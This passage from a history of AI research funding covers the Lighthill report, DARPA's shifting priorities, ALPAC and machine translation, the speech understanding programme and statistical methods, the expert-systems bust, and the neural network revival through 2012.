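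Category C was the study of the central nervous system by computer. It included models of the brain and of human behaviour, some of which used neural networks. Lighthill found some success here too.

The B in category B stood for "bridge" or "building robots". This category covered attempts to connect A and C in a general science of machine intelligence, such as building a robot that could coordinate hand and eye and solve everyday problems. Lighthill judged it a failure. He expected that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B.

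Lighthill's main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot can take any of ten actions at each step, it must consider a million (10⁶) sequences to plan six steps ahead by checking every possibility, and a trillion (10¹²) to plan twelve. Rules of thumb can eliminate most of these, but Lighthill observed that people had to write such rules separately for each kind of problem, which defeated the purpose of a general method.

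Other researchers reached similar conclusions when they applied the new mathematics of computational complexity to planning, game playing and reasoning. The central problems in these areas belonged to classes for which nobody had an efficient general method. Symbolic AI faced a real technical obstacle in the 1970s, just as neural networks had in the 1960s. Unlike neural networks, symbolic AI had a rich sponsor at the time, and this was the difference that mattered for its survival.

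The three categories were also an effective way to attack AI's funding. AI researchers had presented narrow programs as steps towards general intelligence, and that connection justified funding AI as a separate subject. According to Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), as Haigh summarises it, blurring the categories had let them make vast promises but also left them vulnerable to anyone who challenged the connection. If A belonged to engineering and C to psychology, a laboratory that claimed to unite them could justify its funding only with promises.

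The council published the report in 1973 with comments from Michie and three other scientists, and that May Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. In the usual account, the government then ended support for AI research at most British universities, with Edinburgh as the main target. Haigh gives no figure for this loss. Some of it may have been relabeling, since Lighthill had approved of both practical automation and research on the brain, and researchers who could describe a project as either still had a case for funding.

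Lighthill's categories did not correspond to paradigms. Symbolic programs appeared in all three, and neural networks had a respectable place in category C. If the council had moved Michie's money into brain modelling, British neural network research might have benefited directly. But at Edinburgh the council wanted to withdraw money from a laboratory, and Lighthill's approval of category C did not lead to a budget for it.

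### Lighthill in America

Historians disagree about whether Lighthill's report also hurt AI in the United States. According to the National Research Council, the report led the Pentagon to set up the American Study Group, a panel that included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same doubts. In its account, the panel's work informed George Heilmeier, an official in the Pentagon's research office who later became DARPA's director, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics and into research with definite military goals.

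This change hurt SRI, which had won ARPA's support with its robot, Shakey. Now the same agency was losing interest in robots.

The Council relies on the sociologist James Fleck for the last link in this chain, but it also cites the AI researcher Saul Amarel, who maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country". The order of events gives Amarel's view some support, because American officials were asking similar questions before Lighthill wrote his report. ARPA had reviewed its projects for military relevance in 1967, and Lukasik had demanded results from AI by 1971.

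Heilmeier, who took over in 1975 according to Roland, also had his own reasons. He asked six questions of every proposal in any field, covering the limits of current practice, the state of the technology, what was new in the idea, how to measure success, what the milestones were and how he would know the researchers were making progress. Roland connects his severity to the mood in Washington after Vietnam and Watergate, and adds that the Pentagon kept the habits it had formed under the Mansfield Amendment even after Congress relaxed the wording. Heilmeier would probably have treated AI much the same without the Lighthill report, though it may have made robotics an easier target.

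How much AI researchers lost under Heilmeier is uncertain. Feigenbaum called him harsh on AI but could remember only small cuts to his own budget, if any. He also recalled that J.C.R. Licklider, during his second term as head of the computing office in 1974 and 1975, at the start of the supposed AI winter, had told him to double his funding request. The request grew from about $200,000 to $800,000 over several years.

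Feigenbaum's position was unusual. DENDRAL already solved a practical problem, so he could answer Heilmeier's questions more easily than a robotics laboratory could. He was also better protected than laboratories that depended on DARPA alone, because he had a second sponsor, the National Institutes of Health. It eventually gave his group at least a million dollars a year and, in total, more than ARPA did.

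The Council's statement that money for the three main universities did not fall much also needs some care, because it refers mainly to the years under Roberts and draws on published histories and interviews with heads of research centres more than on funding records. Even level funding would have lost value to inflation. A White House official in 1970 allowed 5 per cent a year for rising prices, and at that rate a budget fixed in dollars loses more than a fifth of its value in five years.

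Even so, DARPA mostly changed the kind of symbolic AI it funded, moving away from robots and open-ended research and towards programs with a definite use. Neural networks were in no position to benefit, because researchers could not yet train multilayer networks and would have had even more trouble than SRI naming milestones and a measure of success. A funder that demands quick results can thus end up protecting the leading approach, because that approach usually has more results to show.

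### Was there a first AI winter?

Popular histories now often describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter and name Lighthill's report as its main cause. Haigh argues that there was no such winter, at least for the field as a whole, and that the idea comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history. He does not dispute the later winter, which began in the late 1980s.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership thus grew 2.8-fold, or about 23 per cent a year, during what should have been the worst part of the winter.

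The ACM grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. SIGART's membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, and by 1978 it was more than five times its 1969 level and included one in eleven ACM members. Haigh adds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, and that an international AI conference in 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people. In 1979, AI researchers founded a national association.

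These figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse, but they measure interest, not funding. A student or a programmer at a bank could join SIGART without a research grant, so membership could rise quickly while the average researcher had less to spend. The ACM was also an American society, so the closure of a few British laboratories would hardly have affected its numbers.

Haigh accepts that the best-known laboratories may have suffered while the field grew. People from the few places that ARPA had favoured later produced many of the memoirs and speeches from which others learned the history, so a real loss at MIT or SRI could have been remembered as a loss for all of AI. Feigenbaum's recollections are a partial exception, since he worked at one of the favoured universities and remembered the 1970s as difficult but well funded.

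Membership figures also cannot show whether one paradigm gained on another. The programme of the 1977 conference is a little more informative. Six of its nine invited papers came from researchers in the symbolic tradition, namely Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, McCarthy and people trained by Simon or his former student Feigenbaum. The organisers might have overlooked neural network researchers anyway, because many of those who remained worked outside the AI community. But eight years after the Mansfield Amendment and four years after Lighthill's report, the founders of symbolic AI and their students still dominated the field.

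## Machine translation and speech recognition after their funding ended

In both machine translation and speech recognition, the main US funder stopped paying and a different paradigm later took over. Most of the leading projects of the 1960s and 1970s relied on knowledge of language that researchers had written down by hand. By the late 1990s, most researchers in both fields were instead estimating probabilities from texts and recordings. The new methods came largely from people whom the cuts hardly affected, which is a reason to doubt that the cuts caused the change.

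### What the translation committee found

The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded machine translation research for about a decade when they asked for a review of it. The review committee, ALPAC, began work in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins, two of its members were former translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the field's progress.

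The committee found no shortage of human translators. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. Machine output was also hard to read. In one test with physics documents, readers of raw machine translations were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension.

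The cost comparison was less one-sided than later summaries suggest. The Air Force's machine translation system, whose output human editors corrected, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. In-house government translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. The well-known claim that machine translation cost twice as much as human translation fits only the cheapest service, which used freelancers and charged $16 per 1,000 English words.

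The committee printed samples that show the technical problem. One system turned a list of laboratory animals into "dogs, mice, KRYSY, the maritime piglets". It left the Russian word for rats untranslated and translated the name for guinea pigs word by word. Another produced "cages of different fabrics" instead of cells of different tissues, because both Russian nouns have two meanings.

Choosing the right meaning of a word often takes knowledge of the world. *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) recounts that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had begun research on machine translation at MIT in 1951, made this point in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen". People know that "pen" here must mean an enclosure, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could make such choices without a vast encyclopaedia.

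ALPAC counted $19.8 million of government spending on machine translation and related work between 1953 and 1965. Hutchins estimates that American translation research received closer to $12 million or $13 million, because ALPAC's total also covered general linguistics, a group in Britain and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

As with neural networks, a famous publication has been blamed for a decline that had already begun. Some of the funding for machine translation was gone before the committee published its report in November 1966. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $1.5 million in 1959 and about $0.6 million a year in 1962 and 1963. Its spending rose to $2 million in 1964, then fell to $0.7 million in 1965. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown's funding stopped in 1963, Harvard gave up in 1964, and MIT gave up in 1965.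 Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975.

The committee wanted research on language to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, at four or five centres. This was more than the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year, so on paper the proposal redirected the funding and increased it. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the National Academy of Sciences' policy committee, passed on the recommendation out of concern that the report "read in isolation" might end support for computational linguistics as well.

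That fear seems to have been justified. Researchers in information retrieval, for example, lost interest in computational linguistics as a whole, and later accounts describe a funding winter for all language research. The sponsors took the committee's advice to end funding far more seriously than its recommendations for spending.

### Translation research elsewhere

The committee had considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian. Other governments had different needs. Canada had to publish in English and French, and the European Communities had to translate among all their official languages. Hutchins describes a good deal of work abroad during the American gap:

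| Place | Work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A project at the University of Montreal, from 1970 | Its Météo system translated weather forecasts from 1976, but an attempt at aircraft manuals failed and the project ended in 1981 |
| France | Grenoble University, from 1960 | A Russian–French system, then the influential Ariane design, which never came into regular use |
| West Germany | Saarbrücken, from 1967 | An experimental system for several languages |
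| Soviet Union | Research on a theory linking meaning to text, and a translation centre in Moscow, from 1976 | English–Russian and German–Russian systems |
| Japan | Kyoto University and most of the large computer companies, mainly in the 1980s | Commercial products that needed heavy human editing |

Foreign funding only partly made up for the American cuts. Foreign sponsors paid for work on their own languages and in their own laboratories, so they did little for the American groups that had lost their grants. One exception was the German company Siemens, which revived the Texas project in 1978. The report also did damage abroad. Hutchins (2014) writes that it had a great impact in the Soviet Union and Europe.

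The US government remained a customer for machine translation. In 1970 the Air Force replaced its old system with Systran, a commercial program by Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962. The European Commission bought a version of Systran in 1976.

The surviving projects kept the same paradigm. Rules for grammar, vocabulary and word order dominated machine translation until the end of the 1980s, although some groups supplemented them with statistics. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had already drawn on statistics in the 1949 memorandum that started American research, and the RAND Corporation had analysed a large collection of Russian physics texts statistically. The American funding cut affected both approaches because the committee had judged the goal of machine translation rather than any one way of reaching it.

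The change came from IBM, whose researchers had seen statistical methods succeed in speech recognition. In the late 1980s they applied these methods to translation in a system called Candide, using the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The program first matched corresponding passages, then estimated how likely each English word was to correspond to each French one. If "maison" often appeared in sentences whose English versions contained "house", and rarely elsewhere, the program gave that pair a high probability without using a dictionary or grammar rules. Almost half of the phrases it translated either matched the official version or were acceptable alternatives, which surprised most researchers.

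Japanese groups were moving away from pure rules at about the same time. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto had proposed in 1981 that a program should look up how people had translated similar phrases, and experiments began towards the end of the decade. Japan had not had a cut like the American one, so researchers evidently did not need a long gap in funding to turn from rules to data.

### DARPA's speech programme

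Pierce also attacked speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he complained about mad scientists and untrustworthy engineers who believed that a machine could recognise ordinary continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts of ARPA started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce chaired.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone, according to the National Research Council. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. He committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN)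 and System Development Corporation.

Carnegie Mellon built two quite different systems. One, Hearsay, divided the work among modules for different kinds of knowledge, such as sounds, words and grammar. The modules wrote their guesses into a shared database called a "blackboard", where other modules could use or revise them. If the sound module could not distinguish between two words, the grammar module might rule one out.

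Harpy used a single network in which every permitted sentence was a path. It followed only the few most promising paths at a time, which made it much faster. In the final tests it had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5 per cent of sentences. Hearsay-II was similarly accurate but 2 to 20 times slower. BBN's system understood about half of its test sentences.

On these figures, Harpy had met the target. But nobody had worked out the details of the tests at the start, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives without producing a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". By then DARPA was under George Heilmeier, who asked how each proposal's success would be measured, and the agency declined to fund the second five years.

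The Carnegie Mellon work continued until 1976, according to the programme's own documents, although popular histories, and lists of AI funding cuts based on them, often say that DARPA cancelled it in 1974. Erman and Lesser (1978), who worked on Hearsay-II, wrote that they had demonstrated it in September 1976, at the end of the five-year project. A timeline in a DARPA presentation by Olive (2006) dates the programme from 1971 to 1976. The story that the system only understood words in a particular order may be a garbled description of Harpy, which could recognise only the sentences in its network.

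So DARPA declined to renew a project rather than cancelling one halfway. At the original rate, the refusal cost the field about $15 million over five years. Marvin Denicoff, the naval official who had doubted that more money would help Rosenblatt, thought speech research deserved better. He persuaded DARPA to pay for a study that recorded what each group had achieved and where it had failed.

### Treating speech as a problem of probability

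The hidden Markov model eventually won. It treats speech as a chain of states that the program cannot observe, such as the successive sounds in a word. Each state has certain probabilities of leading to other states and of producing particular sound patterns. The program looks for the chain that most probably produced the sound patterns it receives. It learns the probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to write them down.

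Suppose a speaker says "It was a" and then something that could be "grey day" or "grade A". The recording fits "grade A" a little better: those words would produce this sound with probability 0.3, against 0.2 for "grey day". But "grey day" is ten times as likely to follow "It was a", say 0.001 against 0.0001. The program multiplies the two numbers for each candidate:

"grey day": 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002

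"grade A": 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.00003

It therefore chooses "grey day", without any rule of grammar.

The model assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. The assumption is not quite true of speech, but it makes the search manageable. With 100 states and 50 steps there are 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible chains, a combinatorial explosion of the kind that Lighthill thought would defeat AI. But under this assumption the program needs to keep only the best chain leading to each state, which takes about 100 × 100 comparisons per step, or 500,000 in all.

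Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, had worked out the theory by 1967. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students, brought it to Carnegie Mellon and used it in a program called Dragon. One writer quoted by the National Research Council called their decision to use it "way out of step" with AI at Carnegie Mellon, because the program contained nothing but numbers. Dragon soon began to outperform competing systems.

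Dragon was part of DARPA's speech programme, so the agency had paid for an early version of the winning method before it refused the renewal. According to the abstract of the thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy's design drew on both Dragon and the first version of Hearsay. Harpy kept a network of states like Dragon's but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

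The Bakers finished their doctorates in 1975 and joined IBM, one of very few organisations working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary. IBM paid for Frederick Jelinek's group to develop statistical models of language. One common kind, the *n*-gram model, estimates the probability of a word from the one or two words before it by counting how often they occur together in a large body of text. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) repeats a joke, usually credited to Jelinek, that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

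Company support also had drawbacks. The Bakers' 1,000-word program took about an hour to decode a sentence on an IBM mainframe, and they grew impatient with IBM's reluctance to sell something simpler. In 1979 they moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which left the speech business less than three years later. They founded their own company, Dragon Systems, which survived on custom projects, simpler products and government contracts. DARPA gave it the first of several contracts in 1986. By then the agency was again funding research on the method, which the Bakers had begun developing with DARPA money.

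### Shared data and annual tests

DARPA returned to large-scale speech funding in 1984 as part of its Strategic Computing Program. Charles Wayne, who restarted the agency's speech and language work, needed to answer the old charge that the field relied on glamour and deceit, and he did so with evaluation. Church (2017) argues in *Emerging trends* that no programme without evaluation could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

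Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, calls the method the "common task". DARPA gave every group the same recordings and transcripts for training, then tested all the systems on new recordings and scored them the same way. Afterwards the groups met to explain how their systems worked. The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

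This settled in advance the question that had wrecked the earlier programme. It also attracted groups that DARPA did not fund, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. According to the National Research Council, every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon appeared in commercial products. Liberman and Wayne's history, as summarised by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, also credits strong funding over several years, growing data sets and faster computers.

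The tests favored groups that trained their systems on data, because the shared recordings were a valuable subsidy to them and much less useful to groups that wrote rules by hand. By the early 1990s, collecting enough data had become too expensive even for many large companies, and in 1992 DARPA helped found a consortium to distribute it.

An annual test also discourages researchers from trying immature methods. A new method usually performs worse at first than one that dozens of groups have been improving for years, and researchers who switch to it may have to explain a bad score to their sponsor. The Council therefore warns that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches, and critics saw them as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research.

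Church and Liberman recall that the main computational linguistics conferences went from having very few statistical papers in 1990 to very few non-statistical ones ten years later. This narrowing did not last, and they think shared tests later helped neural networks because researchers who had dismissed the approach could see it get the best results.

Scored tests have an advantage over funding cuts for a funder who wants to influence which paradigm wins. A cut can remove only the funder's own share of the money, whereas DARPA's tests changed what unfunded laboratories in other countries worked on. A funder using tests does not need to know in advance which approach is best, but it also cannot decide the result, and tests reward only what they measure. Anyone with a correct transcript can count a speech recogniser's mistakes, but there is no comparable answer key for whether an AI system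 will reliably pursue what its users intend.

### The gap, company money and the tests

The funding gap directly explains little of the shift to statistical methods. Dragon was running by 1975, before DARPA refused the renewal, and the Bakers went to IBM that same year. The refusal did not end the older groups, since Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT all took part again after 1984. In translation, the American gap lasted about twenty years, but no rival to rule-based methods emerged during it. If cutting the leading approach's funding were enough to bring in statistical methods, papers on them should have been common in computational linguistics well before 1990.

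IBM's money better explains how the statistical approach matured. The company supported Jelinek's group through the years when DARPA paid for little speech research, and then supported its move into translation. IBM could afford to keep funding a program that took an hour to process each sentence. Cheaper computers also helped, and they would have helped statistical methods whatever DARPA had decided.

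The tests best explain why the methods spread so quickly from a few groups to nearly everyone. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman (2018) describes the research communities that formed around common tasks as critical to AI's wider move from hand-written rules to machine learning. Liberman directed the consortium that distributed the data, and may give shared tasks more credit than an outsider would. The timing supports the claim for speech, but less so for translation, where IBM had built Candide before the field changed direction.

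If Church is right, Pierce's attacks and the disputed end of the speech programme had made sponsors so suspicious that Wayne could get money in the 1980s only by promising scored tests. The cuts would then have helped statistical methods after all, though indirectly, without anyone planning it, and only after about twenty years.

It is much harder to say what a renewal in 1976 would have done. Carnegie Mellon had people who understood both approaches. With five more years of funding, they might have brought Dragon's probabilities back into Harpy long before 1984, or they might equally have spent the money expanding Hearsay-II's blackboard system.

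## The end of the expert-systems boom and the return of neural networks

DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, which revived speech recognition research in 1984, gave American AI far more money than speech research had received in the 1970s. DARPA announced the programme in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. It expected much of the benefit to come from expert systems, the first branch of symbolic AI to sell well. By 1988 DARPA was cutting its work on expert systems, and neural networks were popular again after American funders had neglected them for almost twenty years.

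Neural networks had started to recover before funders cut support for expert systems, and their recovery stalled a few years after the cut. The episode therefore only resembles the result a funder would want, in which one paradigm loses funding and another then rises.

### Expert systems and the machines that ran them

An expert system has a knowledge base of facts and rules collected from specialists, and an inference engine that applies them to new cases. A medical system might contain the rule that if a patient has certain symptoms and test results, a certain infection is likely. According to Roland, Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that XCON, the expert system that configured its computer orders, was saving it $40 million a year by the mid-1980s.

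Writing the rules took a great deal of skilled labour. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, took 20 person-years to write, or about 24 per person per year. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules. At MYCIN's pace, each would have taken more than 1,200 person-years.

DARPA hoped to avoid much of this work with a "shell", an empty expert system that programmers could fill with rules for any subject. It also wanted the finished systems to apply 12,000 rules a second, when existing ones applied 50 to 100. It gave the job to two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both of which Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had helped found. Teknowledge did not yet have a comparable product, and IntelliCorp had recently been a genetics software company.

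Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language of symbolic AI. Several new firms made these machines and gained customers from the boom in expert systems.

Fear of Japan helped DARPA win money from Congress. Japan's trade ministry had started its Fifth Generation project in October 1981. The project emphasized symbolic AI, and Olazaran puts its budget at $850 million over ten years. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland's history, reports that most Western evaluations call the project a failure or at least a poor investment. Roland thinks it improved Japan's computing infrastructure without putting the country ahead of the United States.

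Federal funding for AI in the United States rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council, and the share for applied research rose from 58 to 69 per cent. These totals probably overstate what AI researchers received. The Council's 1986 total includes $116 million for Strategic Computing, which is the figure Roland gives for the programme's entire allocation that year. That money also had to cover microchips, parallel computers and a $12 million computing centre that Congress had ordered for Syracuse University. But federal AI funding outside the programme also grew quickly, from $57 million to $159 million.

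### Who cut the money, and why

The federal deficit led to the first cuts in Strategic Computing's funding. In December 1985 a new law required automatic spending cuts, and by July 1986 the budget of DARPA's computing office had fallen from $244.5 million to $169.4 million. Strategic Computing's AI funding fell relatively little, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, while its funding for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million.

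Jack Schwartz made the deliberate cut to AI. He was a computer scientist at New York University who took over the office in the autumn of 1987. According to Roland, Schwartz compared research managers to swimmers and surfers. A swimmer picks a destination and struggles towards it against the current, while a surfer waits for a good wave. Schwartz thought DARPA's budget was too small for swimming and that parallel computing was the good wave.

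Schwartz thought AI's current methods broke down as problems grew larger and that money could not produce the missing ideas, though he did not think AI was impossible. More money, he said, would be like adding galley slaves to a boat to row to the moon. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he argued that expert systems worked because clever programmers had narrowed the problem, and that nobody had found general principles behind them. If so, there was little hope of building an expert-system shell that would suit every subject.

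Schwartz visited the contractors himself. Richard Fikes of IntelliCorp recalled standing at the opposite end of a hotel dining hall from Schwartz, with fifteen minutes or less to justify the company's funding. At Carnegie Mellon, Schwartz listened to a presentation on three years of measured progress and replied that he saw no new ideas.

His office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a cut of about a third. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. DARPA also cancelled its driverless vehicle after spending more than $13 million on it. Speech recognition, which could show steady improvement on standard tests, received more money.

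Schwartz moved what money he could into parallel computers and their software. He had helped to design a parallel computer himself, so he was not entirely neutral. He also started small programmes in machine learning and "neural modelling". He therefore redirected funding, but most of it went to hardware that any approach might use, and only a little to the rival paradigm.

The cut was also partly temporary. Robert Simpson, who managed AI programmes under Schwartz, compiled a list of more than 80 working or prototype AI systems and argued widely that the price of one bomber would pay for a decade of AI research. He did not persuade Schwartz, but Schwartz's superior, Craig Fields, restored much of the funding for basic AI research for 1991.

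### The market collapsed separately

The makers of Lisp machines faced competition that DARPA did not cause. General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and other companies were becoming fast and cheap, and buyers who could run Lisp on them had little reason to pay for a special machine. Customers also wanted expert systems to work with their existing software. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, insisted on programs written in the common language C, but DARPA's second contract with Teknowledge did not let the company use the money to translate its shell from Lisp.

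According to Roland, the trouble began in the commercial market and then reached DARPA. The budget figures support this, since federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988. A cut of $16 million over two years, spread across robotics, vision and language as well as expert systems, was too small to bring down an industry that relied mainly on private customers and venture capital. However, the National Research Council says the market for Lisp machines was clearly tied to Strategic Computing. That market's collapse must have made Schwartz's scepticism easier to defend.

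Private money could not make up for the cut because investors were leaving at the same time. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp both failed to produce the general shell and went back to consulting and custom software.

Expert systems outlasted the boom. A 1997 estimate put the number of stand-alone systems in use at more than 12,000 and the North American market at about $250 million a year. A planning program from Strategic Computing helped to organise American military transport in the Gulf War, and a later director of DARPA said it had repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within months. But people stopped expecting more rules and faster computers to lead to general intelligence. DARPA got its faster computers, but *ARPA and SCI* points out that expert systems had no way to use them. Even a processor a thousand times faster would not fix a shortage of hand-written knowledge.

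### Small groups in other fields

Neural network research had continued through the 1970s, mostly outside AI. Olazaran names Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Igor Aleksander and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson, Leon Cooper, Jack Cowan and Michael Arbib in the United States. The list is incomplete, but it includes a much stronger European group than the field had in the days of the perceptron.

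Many of these researchers presented their work as neuroscience or psychology. Willshaw and von der Malsburg, for example, studied how nerve fibres growing from one sheet of cells to another could form an orderly map, in which neighbouring cells in one sheet connect to neighbouring cells in the other. Kohonen later turned this idea into a general method for training networks to organise data without labelled examples. Others modelled memory, using networks that could recall a whole pattern from part of it.

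Fukushima worked in the laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. In 1980 he published a network design in which each unit takes input from a small patch of an image and the same pattern detector repeats across the image. The network that won the decisive contest in 2012 used the same arrangement. The work NHK funded proved more important to the field than the national project in symbolic AI that Japan's government was preparing at the time.

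Some researchers left neural-network research. David Marr, who had published influential theories of the brain's networks around 1970, moved to vision research within symbolic AI. He came to think that describing neurons could not explain what vision was for.

### The revival of the 1980s

One argument for neural networks was based on the brain's speed. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet a person can recognise a face in a few hundred milliseconds. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard calculated in 1982 that the brain must finish such a task in fewer than about a hundred successive steps, while AI programs of the time needed millions. The brain must therefore do many things at once, as a neural network does.

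The Parallel Distributed Processing group made the most influential case for neural networks. Its leaders, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, were psychologists, and it began at the University of California, San Diego, where Hinton had gone after struggling to find support in Britain. Its two main funders were the Office of Naval Research, which had once paid for the perceptron, and the System Development Foundation, a private body whose money came from the sale of System Development Corporation, a contractor in DARPA's 1970s speech programme. Neither funder required the group to persuade other AI researchers first.

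In 1986, the year *Nature* published the back-propagation paper, the group published two volumes on its approach. Back-propagation could train hidden units, which the groups of the 1960s had been unable to do. The researchers showed that it could learn exclusive-or and parity, problems that critics had used against perceptrons. According to Olazaran, they also took advantage of symbolic AI's weaknesses in speech, pattern recognition and common-sense reasoning.

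Almost 2,000 people went to a neural network conference in San Diego in June 1987, a few months before Schwartz took office, so his cut did not start the revival. Disappointment with expert systems may have helped it, though. In the foreword to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), Jasper Lupo, the official who commissioned the study, recalls that AI was then going through "a serious re-examination" and mentions that Europe and Japan were promoting their own national programmes.

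Lupo worked in DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, not in the office that ran most of the agency's AI research. When he asked for position papers, he received almost 300. The study ran from October 1987 to February 1988, and its panels heard about 250 presentations. Marvin Minsky was among those who spoke to them. Bernard Widrow, who had left neural networks for signal processing in the 1960s, directed the study. The steering committee included three former heads of the agency, among them Stephen Lukasik, who had protected symbolic AI, and George Heilmeier, who had demanded results from it.

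Widrow wrote that US agencies had begun to fund neural networks "at low levels" and that exaggerated claims were making the field controversial. Lupo personally believed that neural networks would bring the next major advance in computing. Many members of the panels worked on neural networks, so a favourable report was likely.

The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. In November 1988, DARPA announced only $33 million over 17 months, after which it would review the results and decide whether to continue, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. That was about $23 million a year, less than half the rate the study had proposed. It was still a large sum for a field that had relied on small grants, and not far below what Schwartz's office spent on all AI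 and robotics in 1989.

Researchers also took up neural networks in laboratories that DARPA was funding for other work. After the driverless vehicle was cancelled, Carnegie Mellon continued with its own test vehicles. One of them used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely ignored, and drove at up to 62 miles an hour on a highway.

### The lean years

The enthusiasm faded in the 1990s. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, according to the National Research Council. This left less money for open-ended work of any kind.

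Competition from other methods probably harmed neural networks more than the smaller budget did. Support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting examples into classes, had a clearer mathematical theory and fewer settings to adjust. They often performed as well as neural networks, or better, on the small data sets of the time. By 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a conference founded in 1987 largely for neural network researchers, had noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

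At Bell Laboratories, Vladimir Vapnik developed support vector machines while Yann LeCun, in the same department, trained neural networks to read handwriting. By 1998 LeCun's networks were reading millions of bank cheques a day. This commercial success did not bring other researchers back to neural networks, perhaps because reading digits looked like a narrow problem.

DARPA then reduced its support for university computing research. In 2005 the agency told a Senate committee that its total spending on computer science had risen from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the amount going to universities had fallen from $214 million to $123 million. More of the work was classified or had to meet a milestone every year or so, which suited companies better than professors with graduate students. Researchers turned to the National Science Foundation, which did not have nearly enough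 money to fund all the additional proposals.

This change did not favour one paradigm over another. Neural network researchers had little DARPA money left to lose, and some gained from the new emphasis on demonstrations. LeCun, by then at New York University, received DARPA support for networks that helped a robot navigate rough ground. But researchers in the United States who wanted several years of funding for an unfashionable method now had one fewer possible source.

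### The Canadian programme and 2012

Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped to attract him with support for basic research and a light teaching load. In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a programme under his leadership called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, along with neuroscientists, psychologists and physicists.

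The budget was a few hundred thousand dollars a year, about what Strategic Computing had spent every day or two in 1987. That was too little for large machines or many salaries, and most members already had university posts. The money mainly paid for them to meet, exchange unpublished results and train one another's students, at a time when they had trouble getting papers into the main conferences.

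In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train networks with many layers by first training one layer at a time on unlabelled data. The method worked well enough to persuade people that deep networks were worth another try, and the name "deep learning" spread with it. Researchers later found that they could usually skip this first step if they had enough labelled examples and computing power.

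The breakthrough came in 2012 in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had five guesses to identify the main object in each picture from 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students, entered a network they had trained with him on 1.2 million pictures. Its five guesses missed the correct answer in 15.3 per cent of cases, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for computer games.

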